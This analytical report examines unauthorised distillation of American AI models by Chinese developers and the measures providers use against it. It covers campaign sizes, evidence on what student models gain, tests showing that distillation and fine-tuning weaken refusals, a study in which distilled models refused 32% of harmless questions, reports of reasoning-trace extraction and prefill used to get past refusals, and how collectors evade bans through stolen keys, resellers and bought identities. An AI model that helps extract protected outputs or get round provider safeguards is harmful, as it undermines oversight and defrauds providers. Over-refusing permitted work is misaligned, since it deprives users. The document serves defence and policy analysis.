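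A natural yardstick is the fine-tuning data behind DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* estimated this dataset at 6.4 billion tokens, assuming about 8,000 tokens for each of 800,000 examples. DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives the actual size as 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in all.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Tokens at Lambert's rate | Multiple of R1's 4.3 billion |
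|---|---|---|---|
| Google's unnamed sender | 100,000 | 1–2.5 billion | 0.2–0.6 |
| DeepSeek, disclosed in February | 150,000 | 1.5–3.75 billion | 0.3–0.9 |
| Moonshot, disclosed in February | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | 8–20 |
| MiniMax, disclosed in February | 13 million | 130–325 billion | 30–75 |
| DeepSeek, July | 12.1 million | 121–303 billion | 28–70 |
| Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | 1.5–3.8 trillion | 350–880 |

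CNAS argued in June that even if the tokens were divided among the three companies Anthropic named in February, each share would exceed R1's dataset "by orders of magnitude". An equal split gives each company 50 to 133 billion tokens, which is 8 to 21 times the 6.4 billion that CNAS cites, or roughly one order of magnitude. The real split was far from equal. DeepSeek's share was smaller than either estimate of the dataset's size, and even MiniMax's was at most 51 times CNAS's figure. "Orders of magnitude" would describe only Alibaba's summer campaign, which Anthropic disclosed three months later.

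Even these totals may be much too high, because a coding agent usually resends the whole session with every request. Suppose a session has 20 exchanges and each adds 1,000 tokens of new text. The first exchange contains 1,000 tokens, the second 2,000 and the last 20,000. Together they contain 210,000 tokens, an average of 10,500 per exchange, which is within Lambert's range. But only 20,000 of those tokens are distinct text. MiniMax mostly collected coding and tool use, so the distinct text it collected could be a small fraction of the estimate. Anthropic could calculate the amount from its logs, but it has published only exchange counts.

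The comparison with R1 is skewed further in the same direction because R1's 4.3 billion tokens are what remained after filtering. DeepSeek sampled several answers to each reasoning problem, kept only the correct ones, and threw out reasoning that mixed languages or ran to long paragraphs. A collector would probably have to discard a lot of what it gathered too.

### What a token count misses

Tokens are cheap for anyone who already has a model good enough to write them. DeepSeek reports that creating R1's fine-tuning data took 5,000 hours of GPU time, worth about $10,000. At the $60 per million tokens that OpenAI charged for o1's output when R1 came out, the same volume of text would have cost about $260,000. Neither price is a good guide to what the text is worth to a developer whose own model can't produce it.

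Reasoning traces can matter more than volume. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) trained a student model on a larger model's answers to 10,000 prompts. The student scored 67.8% on a maths test when the training answers included the reasoning and 31.4% when they didn't. Removing the reasoning made no real difference to the student's coding, perhaps because a working program already shows how to solve the problem. A provider that hides its traces may therefore have protected its model's maths ability much better than its coding ability.

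Grading is the hardest use to measure in tokens, because when a collector asks the teacher model to mark a student model's work, most of the text may be the student's own and the useful part may be a single number. CNAS thinks the effect of grading probably depends heavily on how long the graded problems are. In *How distillation is used today* (summer 2026), Lambert argues that using a top model as a grader during reinforcement learning is messy, too expensive and unlikely to help much.

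The subject of the collector's prompts also matters. Lambert expects distillation to help most when a developer enters a new field, citing CritPt, a set of physics research problems on which American models are far ahead. A few thousand good answers there could be more useful than millions in school maths, which many models already do well. Lambert says good prompts are often the hardest part of a dataset to obtain, so a provider can learn something about a collector's competence by reading them.

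More answers from a stronger teacher model don't reliably produce a better student model. Lambert reports that researchers building open reasoning datasets have struggled to benefit from the strongest teachers, and that the best teacher is often a smaller model they didn't expect.

### How much students gain

In 2023, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues found that models trained on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT output picked up its style but gained little ability on tasks the training data didn't cover well. Long reasoning traces have since made distillation much more effective. The best public evidence comes from DeepSeek, which distilled R1 into smaller Qwen and Llama models.

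Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares results on AIME (an American school maths competition), MATH (a broader set of competition problems) and GPQA (a test of graduate-level science).

| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
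| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The larger students came very close to the teacher's performance. Epoch AI's notes describe their training as distillation from full token probabilities, which API customers usually can't get, but DeepSeek's paper describes ordinary fine-tuning on the 800,000 written examples. The result is therefore more relevant to unauthorised distillation than Epoch AI suggests.

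DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning alone, without R1's answers. It scored 47.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the version distilled from R1. This is about the closest public test of what a teacher model adds, but it covers only one model, and a longer or better reinforcement learning run might have narrowed the difference.

Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 improved GPQA scores as much as several times more pre-training compute would have, and MATH scores as much as at least hundreds of times more. It distrusts such a large difference between two tests, so it looks for broader evidence. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training recipe. OpenAI's small models are probably several times smaller than the models they were distilled from, and people preferred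 GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Epoch AI concludes, with little confidence, that distillation can reduce the compute a developer needs several-fold but probably can't make up for having a tenth of a competitor's compute.

*Distillation Scaling Laws*, a controlled 2025 study, trained student and teacher models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. It found that distillation can beat ordinary pre-training with the same amount of compute if the teacher already exists, but usually not if the developer has to train a teacher for just one student. The first case applies to an unauthorised collector, because the provider has already trained the teacher. However, the study used the teacher's token probabilities, so its numbers don't apply directly to text collected through an API.

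Developers who distil describe a more limited role for distillation. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, which also distils other models, explains that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point and that the large gains come from reinforcement learning afterwards. Lambert agrees, and thinks distillation is becoming less important as reinforcement learning takes up more of the training. A student model has to learn from its own attempts during reinforcement learning, and another model's answers can't replace them.

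Lambert describes the number of samples in DeepSeek's grading work as very small. That was fair on the February count, but DeepSeek's July campaign was about 80 times larger. Lambert's doubts about graders may still be right, but a small sample count no longer supports them.

### Is distillation the core of these companies' work?

The NSA, CISA and FBI made the strongest claim in September, calling distillation the "core—not merely a supplement" of the six companies' AI development. They inferred this from the campaigns' "sheer scale" and sophistication. They put the total at billions of tokens over nearly two years, while DeepSeek pre-trained one model, V3, on 14.8 trillion. A token of careful reasoning is worth far more in training than a token of web text, so a few billion could still matter a great deal. The claim therefore depends on how much the text improved the student models, and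 the agencies offer no measurements of that.

The list of what DeepSeek took doesn't help much with this estimate. It includes legal tasks, question answering, coaching and creative writing, which sound more like improvements to an existing product than the basis for one. The entry for Moonshot is more troubling because it includes reinforcement learning, software engineering and maths.

CNAS makes a better argument from the companies' behaviour. They compete in a ruthless market and went to considerable trouble to collect these answers, which would be "a remarkable strategic error" if the effort weren't worthwhile. This is good evidence that distillation is worth its price, but the price is low, particularly through shared subscriptions and resellers, so distillation could be worth buying even if it helps only a little.

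CNAS also cites Chinese engineers. Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, said that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts", and Zhang Chi, a former ByteDance engineer, appeared to confirm in an interview that distillation is widespread. AsiaOne reported that the Shanghai Jiao Tong University team that trained a Qwen model on o1's answers similarly warned that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. These people know the industry, but none of them said how much worse the models would be without distillation.

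CNAS's last piece of evidence is that China has a relatively undeveloped industry for expert-written training data, so its developers may have nothing else to use. The Zyphra essay's simpler explanation is that querying a model is far cheaper and easier than managing human experts, and that China has plenty of experts who could do the work if developers needed them. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* likewise predicts that cutting off distillation would be a temporary setback, and would affect independent companies much more than large technology groups with their own data.

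Even critics of distillation can be inconsistent about its importance. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, calls it "essential" to the rise of Chinese models in the summary but "not decisive" in the conclusion. The White House said in its April memorandum that distilled models can't match the originals' full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this is no longer always true, citing the cybersecurity abilities of Zhipu's GLM 5.1. A student model that outperforms its teachers at something is unlikely to have gained that ability through imitation alone.

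People familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was one factor among several, and present evidence favours their view. Distillation probably saves these companies a good deal of time and computing power, more in some fields than others, but nobody has shown that it is the core of what they do.

### The experiment outsiders can't run

Training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the American models' answers, would be the decisive test. CNAS explains that an outsider would need the developer's base model, its private training data and the collected answers, which are scattered among several American companies. Repeating a full training run would also cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

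Comparing finished models is not a reliable way to estimate what a campaign took. CNAS notes that Chinese models do relatively well on coding and science benchmarks and worse on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI. Distillation could explain this, since science and coding may be easier to extract, but so could a decision to spend scarce computing power on skills that customers pay for. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. The size of this lag is also ambiguous, because companies would fall behind whether they copied each new American model or did their own research with fewer chips.

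A provider could run a smaller experiment, because it has logs of the answers collected from its own model. It could fine-tune one copy of an open model on the logged exchanges and another on the same prompts with answers from an open teacher. The difference between the two copies would show roughly what the provider's model had added. The experiment would leave out the collector's filtering and later reinforcement learning, and the provider would first have to remove personal data from the logs. But the result would be much better evidence than a token count. No provider appears to have published such a test.

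### Do students lose the teacher's safeguards?

Like the White House and the Frontier Model Forum, Cheung warns that a distilled model may lack its teacher's safeguards, but cites no test. The warning is plausible, because a student trained on thousands of maths solutions may have no refusals in its training data. A provider may also block dangerous requests with a separate filter, which a student can't learn from the answers that got through.

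Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, tested whether distillation damages the safeguards a student already has. They took three small models that had been trained to refuse harmful requests and distilled larger models from the same families into them, using 15,000 harmless instructions. They then measured how often the students complied with harmful requests. For comparison, they fine-tuned other copies of the students on the dataset's reference answers, without a teacher. The table gives the largest increase in compliance for each student when training used the model's normal chat format.

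| Student and test | Before | After fine-tuning without a teacher | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion parameters, HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% |
| Gemma, 2 billion, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen, 3 billion, HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% |

Distillation weakened the students' refusals, sometimes badly. But two of the three students became just as compliant when trained without a teacher, so much of the damage seems to come from further training of any kind. Format also mattered. Gemma's figure fell to 19.2% and Qwen's to 17.8% without the special markers that separate the user's words from the model's. Budathoki and colleagues attribute the damage mainly to the student's format, but in the two families where they varied the formats separately, the large increases occurred only when teacher and student used the same format.

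*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes student models that became easier to jailbreak after training on responses from OpenAI's o1-mini that were meant to teach them safety. Jailbreak attempts on o1-mini succeeded 3.1% of the time, and the paper suggests that the students may have magnified this weakness. This case is closer to unauthorised distillation because the students learned only from a commercial model's text.

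Other results suggest the opposite. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that a teacher's reasoning about safety can make a student safer, although students remained less safe than their teachers and a larger teacher wasn't always better. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), distilled reasoning models leaked private information in 49.7% of one set of attacks, compared with 96.5% for ordinary instruction-tuned models. The distilled models were also too cautious in an ethics test, where they refused 32% of harmless questions, compared with 0.5% for the ordinary models. However, their rate of stereotyped answers to harmless prompts roughly doubled.

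A student could also pick up its teacher's refusal behaviour from data unrelated to refusal. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) builds on earlier experiments in which students acquired a teacher's traits from unrelated text. The effect in those experiments depended on teacher and student starting from the same base model, so we can probably infer little from it about a Qwen model trained on Claude's answers.

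The tests therefore show that further training often weakens a model's refusals, so a developer who cares about safety has to check and repair them afterwards. Officials give a broader warning, but nobody has publicly compared a commercial Chinese model with a version trained without answers from American models, so there is no direct evidence that unauthorised distillation made any of these products less safe.

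### A severity scale

A provider still has to decide which cases to deal with first, usually before it knows what the student gained. It can rate each case on four things it can mostly observe.

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, without repeated text | Under 10,000 exchanges | 10,000 to 800,000 | Over 800,000 |
| Target capability | Open models already do it about as well | The teacher is clearly ahead | Dangerous in itself, such as hacking |
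| Traces exposed | None | Reasoning reconstructed in visible answers | Original hidden traces |
| Means of access | The collector's own verified account | False identities or a reseller | Stolen credentials or payment details |

The volume thresholds are rough. Jiang's training set had 10,000 prompts, which was enough to change a small student model's abilities, and R1's had about 800,000 examples. A provider of specialised models might set both thresholds much lower.

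Keeping the four ratings separate is better than adding them up, because a total could rank a large volume of harmless material above a small amount of dangerous material. Alibaba's summer campaign rates high for volume and medium for traces, since its standard instruction made Claude write out its reasoning. Zhipu's attempt to get answers to hacking exercises was probably a small part of its traffic, but Anthropic should have looked at it first.

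## Acting on accounts and access

Once a provider knows which campaign to deal with first, it has to decide what to do about the accounts. No provider appears to have published a complete procedure, but Anthropic's two reports describe most of the steps.

1. Preserve the logs. The provider will need prompts, payment records and network data to link accounts and to judge appeals. Providers have said little about this step, though Anthropic must have kept records to count three months of exchanges. Logs are also risky to hold. According to Anthropic, the requests that Moonshot and DeepSeek relayed to Claude included working passwords for several large Chinese companies and a Russian government database.
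2. Map the cluster. Anthropic says it tries to trace proxy accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one by one.
3. Decide whether to watch or ban. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and so had this choice.
4. Cut off access. When Anthropic is confident that requests belong to a campaign, it blocks them and bans the accounts. In its dating-app case it also banned the operator's throwaway organisations and its employees' own accounts. A ban on the provider's own service may not reach the cloud platforms, though. CNAS points out that a request for Claude through Amazon's cloud goes to Amazon, which promises customers not to share their prompts or answers with the model's developer.
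5. Warn the owners of stolen keys and cards. Anthropic reports that resellers use stolen API keys, but it doesn't mention telling the keys' owners. Delay can be costly. In a separate hacking case in the same report, an intruder used one stolen AI key for about three weeks.
6. Close the route of entry. Anthropic tightened its checks on education, security research and start-up accounts. Google is replacing Gemini keys that don't identify the caller with keys tied to a specific identity. According to DoiT's *The Gemini API key abuse fix is here*, Google set 19 June 2026 as the date for rejecting old keys that have no restrictions on their use.
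7. Check for a return. Anthropic saw Alibaba's traffic move to a second pool of accounts soon after it banned the first. CNAS wants the US government to advise providers to look harder at any new reseller that shares infrastructure, staff, payment channels or routing patterns with one already under sanctions.

### Watching a campaign or banning it at once

The collector keeps every answer it receives, so an immediate ban limits the loss. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day. If each answer contained 1,500 tokens of new text, delaying a ban by one day to keep watching would have given Alibaba about 4.5 billion more tokens, slightly more than DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1.

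But a ban also shows the operator that something about the accounts was detectable. If the provider has found only part of the cluster, the operator can change whatever the accounts had in common, which makes the rest harder to find. This is a serious problem when detection misses many accounts. In one of Khilar's tests, the detector flagged at most 31% of a campaign's accounts.

The MiniMax case shows what a provider can learn by waiting. Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and says this gave it an unprecedented view of the process from data collection to product launch. SecureWorld says the US agencies read MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release as evidence that the company was monitoring Anthropic's releases and had its infrastructure ready. A provider could limit new accounts more tightly in the first days after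 a release, although this would also delay evaluators who test models on release day.

Anthropic doesn't say whether it deliberately delayed banning MiniMax, or how many of the 13 million exchanges took place after it noticed the campaign. Without these details, outsiders can't judge whether the information Anthropic gained was worth what MiniMax extracted in the meantime.

Watching the accounts before banning them is hard to justify if they run on stolen cards or keys, because someone else pays for each extra day. It's also a bad idea if the collector is after something dangerous, such as Zhipu's hacking exercises. If the provider already recognises the traffic, it has little left to learn by waiting. Otherwise, it could set a limit in advance, perhaps three days or 100,000 exchanges, and ban the accounts when they reach it. It could also give them degraded answers while it watches.

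### Identity, ownership and spending limits

Providers also try to make it harder for banned operators to return. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* and Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describe similar document checks. Google's Gemini API guide, *Billing*, instead describes spending limits that depend on payment history and account age. Google may also check identity, since a developer complained in *Gemini API blocked because AI Studio identity verification is pending (Hackathon Deadline)* that the check was still pending.

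| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google's billing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the rule applies | Before some products, features and models | Before some capabilities, in routine checks, or after signs of abuse | When a customer wants to spend more |
| What an individual provides | Physical government ID, sometimes a selfie | Physical government ID, sometimes a live selfie | Contact details and a payment method |
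| What an organisation provides | Legal name, address and, on request, registration number and documents | Legal name, address, registration number and one person's ID | The same as an individual |
| What happens otherwise | The customer keeps existing access | The customer can retry or contact support; after signs of abuse, Anthropic bans accounts that fail | The customer stays at the lower limit |

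OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organisation. If a provider required this of every customer, a collector with 3,500 accounts would need 3,500 people with valid documents. That would raise the collector's costs, but perhaps not enough to deter them. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes a black market in people who pass such checks on someone else's behalf. Its closest price comparison is Worldcoin, which verifies people by scanning their irises and whose scans sold on the black market for under $30. At that price, 3,500 identities would cost less than $105,000.

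Anthropic also restricts access based on ownership. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places such as China, wherever it operates. The rule stops a subsidiary that discloses its parent company, but probably not a shell company like the one MiniMax allegedly set up to resell Claude.

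Regional rules give Anthropic a simpler reason to ban an account, because it doesn't have to prove what the customer did with the answers. In May 2026, Anthropic used these rules to ban researchers who were redesigning toxins with Claude's help. Its biological safety filter had let most of their work through because the same research could lead to medicines.

Google's spending limits slow a collector down without Google having to identify it. A new paying account can spend $250 a month on the Gemini API. The limit rises to $2,000 once the customer has paid $100 and three days have passed since the first payment, and to at least $20,000 once the customer has paid $1,000 and 30 days have passed. Customers can ask for a higher limit, but if Google refuses and bans each account within 30 days, 100 accounts can together spend at most $200,000 a month.

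Discounts and free offers need separate limits because resellers exploit them. According to Qian, resellers collect Anthropic's $5 credit for new API accounts in bulk, and buy access at educational or corporate discounts to resell. They also split a single $200 monthly subscription among several customers, giving each an hourly allowance. Anthropic could make this less profitable by lowering the subscription's usage limits, but that would also reduce usage for programmers who don't share their accounts.

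### What carries over from credential stuffing

The standard defences against credential stuffing still work when a collector has taken over someone else's account. A provider can add a second login step, check passwords against lists of leaked ones, and prompt owners to replace any that match. Alerts about logins from unfamiliar devices also help, because the owner knows whether it was them.

None of these measures helps with accounts the collector opened itself, since it has the right passwords and the alerts go to its own inbox. Rate limits work better against such accounts, although each account in a large cluster can stay below its limit. A CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors, can slow down bulk registration, but a provider can't put one in front of every API request because the API is meant for software.

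Hardware passkeys, small physical devices that prove who is logging in, may be a partial exception. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI has required them since 1 September 2026 for its most advanced cybersecurity models. Forrester warns that this prevents customers from fully automating their use of the API. That would seriously hinder a collector whose software has to run all night, but it would hinder an ordinary business just as much. The requirement therefore makes sense for a small group of approved customers but not for the API as a whole.

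### Why bans alone fail

In February, Anthropic described a proxy network of more than 20,000 accounts. Banning a hundred of them would have removed at most 0.5% of the network. Qian says resellers can replace a banned account within hours because the trade is divided among specialists. Some supply accounts, some supply phone numbers for registration, and others run the servers or sell to the public. A ban may put one reseller out of business, but its suppliers and customers can find another. CloseAI, a reseller that CNAS examined, lists a "ban cost" alongside its ordinary operating expenses.

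A simple calculation shows how such an expense affects the price of tokens. Suppose an account costs *A* dollars to set up, lasts *L* days and produces *Q* million tokens a day. If the operator also pays *p* dollars per million tokens, the total cost per million is

$$c = \frac{A}{LQ} + p$$

The figures below are invented. Each account produces 2 million tokens a day, which would match the average account at Alibaba's peak if each answer were about 2,350 tokens long. Setting up an identity costs $20, a monthly subscription costs $200, and the official API price is $25 per million tokens.

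| How the operator pays | Cost per million tokens if accounts last 20 days | 10 days | 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription (*A* = $220, *p* = 0) | $5.50 | $11.00 | $22.00 |
| By the token, with its own money (*A* = $20, *p* = $25) | $25.50 | $26.00 | $27.00 |
| By the token, with a stolen card (*A* = $20, *p* = 0) | $0.50 | $1.00 | $2.00 |

Halving the life of a subscription account doubles the cost of its tokens. Anthropic would have to ban the account within about four and a half days to make those tokens as expensive as the API's. For a collector who pays by the token, cutting account life from 20 days to 10 raises costs by only 2%. An operator using a stolen card also sees the cost double, but it stays so low that the operator probably doesn't care.

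By the same formula, halving an account's daily output raises the setup cost per token as much as halving its lifetime does. But a lower daily limit affects every heavy user, while a ban affects only the accounts the provider has flagged, rightly or wrongly.

A large company could afford to keep replacing banned accounts. Collecting 4.3 billion tokens, the size of R1's fine-tuning set, would take about 108 subscription accounts that last 20 days each, at a total cost of roughly $24,000. If accounts lasted ten days, it would take 215 and cost $47,000. If they lasted five, it would take 430 and cost $95,000. Bans wouldn't slow the company down much either. If accounts last ten days and each takes six hours to replace, it loses about 2% of its working time.

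Resellers can charge even less than most of these figures suggest. Qian found Claude tokens on sale for as little as 10% of the official price, which would be $2.50 in this example. A reseller that buys subscriptions at $220 each would lose money at that price even if every account lasted 20 days. Stolen cards are one explanation. Another is that some resellers secretly pass customers' requests to a cheaper model. Qian cites an audit of 17 proxies by Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, in which a supposed Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, compared with almost 84% for the real one. So a developer who buys answers from a reseller to train a model may get them from a different model than the one advertised.

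Resellers may also subsidise the price of access by selling saved conversations. Several Chinese developers have said that cheap access is mainly a way to attract customers and that the profit comes from the logs, though Qian couldn't verify how common this is. If a reseller earns enough from the logs, it can keep paying for new accounts even when it sells access at a loss.

Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025). It banned 1.45 million in the second half and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, according to its later updates. These totals cover every kind of violation, and Anthropic doesn't say how many bans concerned distillation. The increase could mean that detection has improved, that abuse has grown, or that the same operators keep coming back, since each replacement account that gets banned adds to the total.

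### What honest users pay

Regional limits exclude far more people than just those at the companies accused of distillation. Qian describes the resellers' customers as professors, students, programmers and hobbyists, and *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* adds start-ups that want a reliable connection. When Anthropic shuts down a reseller's accounts, these customers lose access too. Employees of a Chinese-owned company in Singapore or Berlin also can't use Claude at work, whatever their nationality.

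This exclusion may even help collectors. CNAS notes that distillation campaigns use the networks of resellers sustained by ordinary Chinese customers, whose everyday questions also hide the collectors' prompts. If Anthropic sold to these customers directly, resellers would have less business and campaigns might be easier to spot. Anthropic would reply that the restriction has other reasons too, including the risk that Chinese law could force companies to share data or help the intelligence services. That's a fair reason to keep the restriction, but providers should still count the reseller trade as one of its drawbacks.

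Identity checks reduce privacy for everyone who has to take one. Anthropic says its contractor Persona stores the ID images and selfies, and that Anthropic can look at them when reviewing an appeal but doesn't use them to train models. Even so, TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* found users worried about where their data would end up. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* points out that Anthropic's July 2026 privacy policy covers templates of facial geometry, which Illinois law treats as biometric information. A leaked face template is harder to replace than a leaked password.

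Some bans are mistakes. In April 2026 Anthropic cut off a company with more than 60 accounts, apparently because of a false positive, and the company could appeal only through a web form, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude*. Nothing suggests that this ban concerned distillation, but it shows the danger of acting against whole organisations, the approach Anthropic favours for proxy networks. Banning all of a network's accounts at once leaves the operator fewer to fall back on, but a mistaken ban of this kind stops work for everyone at an innocent company.

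OpenAI has made mistakes on a larger scale. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a thread on the company's forum, a support representative refers to a "mass suspension event" in mid-2026 that OpenAI had since resolved. In *Paying customer blocked by automated False Positive (Antigravity/Gemini CLI)*, a Google customer complained of waiting weeks for an answer to an appeal while Google kept charging the monthly fee. That is one person's account, but any provider could have the same problem if its billing and enforcement systems don't share information.

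Appeals rarely succeed. *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately* cites Anthropic's figures for the second half of 2025, when users made 52,000 appeals and Anthropic reversed 1,700 bans. That is 3.3% of appeals and about 0.1% of all bans. The low rate might mean that Anthropic is nearly always right, that reviewers see too little evidence to change their minds, or that many innocent people never appeal. Anthropic could find out which by having people thoroughly investigate a random sample of bans, including those that nobody appealed.

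The volume of bans makes careful review difficult. If users appealed the 11.4 million bans of early 2026 at the same rate as before, Anthropic would have received about 409,000 appeals in six months, or more than 2,200 a day. The true number may be much lower, because someone who runs thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal each ban.

A user who doesn't know the reason for a decision can't easily challenge it. OpenAI says that its staff can't manually override a verification result and that it won't give further details about a particular decision, though some customers can retry or appeal. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* gives no deadline for a reply and asks users to be patient. Anthropic lets banned users on its personal plans log in to export their data. A provider could offer more useful help to a business that runs on the API, such as a named contact and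 a few days of limited service while a person reviews the case. A collector could exploit those days, but a low usage cap would keep the loss small.

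## Changing what the model returns

A provider that suspects an account of extraction can change what the model returns instead of banning the account, so that the answers still help customers but teach a student model less. Some of these changes withhold information and apply to everyone. Others, which researchers call output perturbation, alter the text itself, and a provider may want to limit those to suspected accounts.

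| Measure | What changes for the customer | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding token probabilities | Answers come without the model's scores for each token | Many providers |
| Summarising reasoning traces | A summary replaces the full trace | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google |
| Removing prefill | The customer can't write the start of the model's reply | Anthropic, since Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 |
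| Adding decoy tools | The session includes descriptions of tools that don't exist | Anthropic, according to leaked Claude Code source |
| Rewriting answers or perturbing how the model chooses words | The text is harder to learn from, and often worse | Research tests |
| Watermarking | The text carries a hidden statistical pattern | Google, in Gemini |

### Holding information back

The simplest measure is to stop returning token probabilities. Student models can then no longer learn from the probabilities the teacher assigned to alternative tokens, although customers also lose a way to judge how confident the model is. An API can even expose part of the model. Jiang cites a 2024 study in which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered one layer of a commercial language model through carefully chosen queries.

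Some services need scores, such as a bank that uses a model to decide which suspicious payments to check first. *Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding random noise to the scores, but only for flagged accounts. It scales the noise to the typical gap between the model's first and second choices. If that gap is 4 points, noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 blurs the scores of unlikely answers but almost never changes the top one. With a standard deviation of 4, the top two swap places about a quarter of the time. Across more than thirty pairings of models and datasets, the accuracy customers would get came within about 1% of the chosen target on average. The method gives a provider good control over scores, but the recorded campaigns mostly collected written answers.

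Hiding the reasoning trace is the more relevant measure against those campaigns, but attackers may still try to extract it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an operation that had been trying to extract what the company calls protected reasoning since early July. The operators manipulated their interactions with the models to reproduce the reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database. A provider therefore has to test and repair this protection like any other security control.

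Hiding traces also means that honest users can't fully check how the model reached its answer. But *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) says that showing summaries instead can stop a model from revealing passwords and API keys it has memorised.

Anthropic has also removed an option called prefill, which let a developer write the first words of Claude's reply and have the model continue. Developers used it for ordinary purposes, such as starting an answer in the right format. Libon and colleagues note that DeepSeek still offers prefill, and take its removal from Claude as a sign that providers consider such options relevant to security. Anthropic may have had other reasons, though, since prefill can also help a user get around a refusal.

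Two further measures came to light when Claude Code's source code leaked. Citing a March 2026 blog post about the leak, Libon and colleagues report that Anthropic's API could silently add fake tools to the instructions for sessions in the company's own command-line program. This was presumably meant to spoil recordings of those sessions, since a model trained on them might learn to call tools that don't exist. The fake tools may do little harm to a programmer who just wants working code, but they would make the record partly false for a researcher studying how Claude uses its tools. The other measure summarised what Claude wrote between tool calls.

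Google's threat analysts mention "real-time proactive defenses" for Gemini, but their account of the 100,000-prompt campaign doesn't show how much a student model could still have learned from the answers.

### Rewording, planting errors and cutting answers short

Jiang's DistillGuard, published in March 2026, compared nine defences that change a finished answer. The teacher was Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, and the student was a smaller Qwen model. The teacher answered 3,000 maths problems, 3,000 programming problems and 4,000 general requests. Jiang applied each defence to the same saved answers and trained a fresh student on each resulting set, so any difference between students should have come from the defence.

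Three of the defences used another model to paraphrase the answers, each at a different setting. In three others, which tested poisoning, the teacher replaced 5%, 15% or 30% of its answers with plausible wrong ones. Two cut answers off at 512 or 1,024 tokens, and the last removed the working and left only the final result. Jiang also scored the altered answers to measure the quality an honest customer would get. The table shows the strongest setting of each kind.

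| Defence | Customer's maths score | Student's maths score | Customer's coding score | Student's coding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 67.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% |
| Full paraphrasing | 72.2% | 69.4% | 87.2% | 90.2% |
| 30% wrong answers | 60.0% | 66.6% | 97.6% | 93.9% |
| 512-token limit | 68.2% | 64.4% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Working removed | 12.6% | 31.4% | 91.5% | 93.9% |

Most of these defences hurt the customer more than the collector. Planting errors in 30% of answers lowered the customer's maths score by 18 points and the student model's by about one. Paraphrasing broke some of the code but didn't stop the student from learning to program. The small gains and losses among students probably mean little, because a score on 500 maths questions can easily shift a few points by chance.

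Removing the working was the only defence that made a big difference to the student, and only in maths. But the customer's score of 12.6% is surprisingly low if the defence simply deleted the working from a finished answer, since the final result should have been as correct as before. Jiang attributes the fall to the missing reasoning, but the deletion may also have lost or garbled many of the results. If so, the student did badly partly because it trained on damaged answers, and the experiment overstates how much a provider gains by hiding traces. It would also overstate the harm to customers, since a model that reasons in a hidden trace can still return a correct result.

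Jiang concludes more generally that a student model can learn about as much from an altered answer as from the original, if the altered answer is still correct and means about the same thing. This fits the paraphrasing results well. A defence therefore has to make the answer less correct or less informative, or work in some other way, such as by watermarking the text. Jiang presents this as an observation about one pair of related models and a very simple collector, and does not claim that it holds generally.

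### Antidistillation sampling

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to avoid this trade-off by changing how the teacher picks its words. The aim was to let a provider show full reasoning traces that a person could follow but that wouldn't help train a student. The method steers the teacher towards tokens that it might have written anyway but that would make a student worse at a chosen task, such as maths.

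The provider doesn't know what student the collector is training, so it uses a stand-in called a proxy student. The procedure has four steps.

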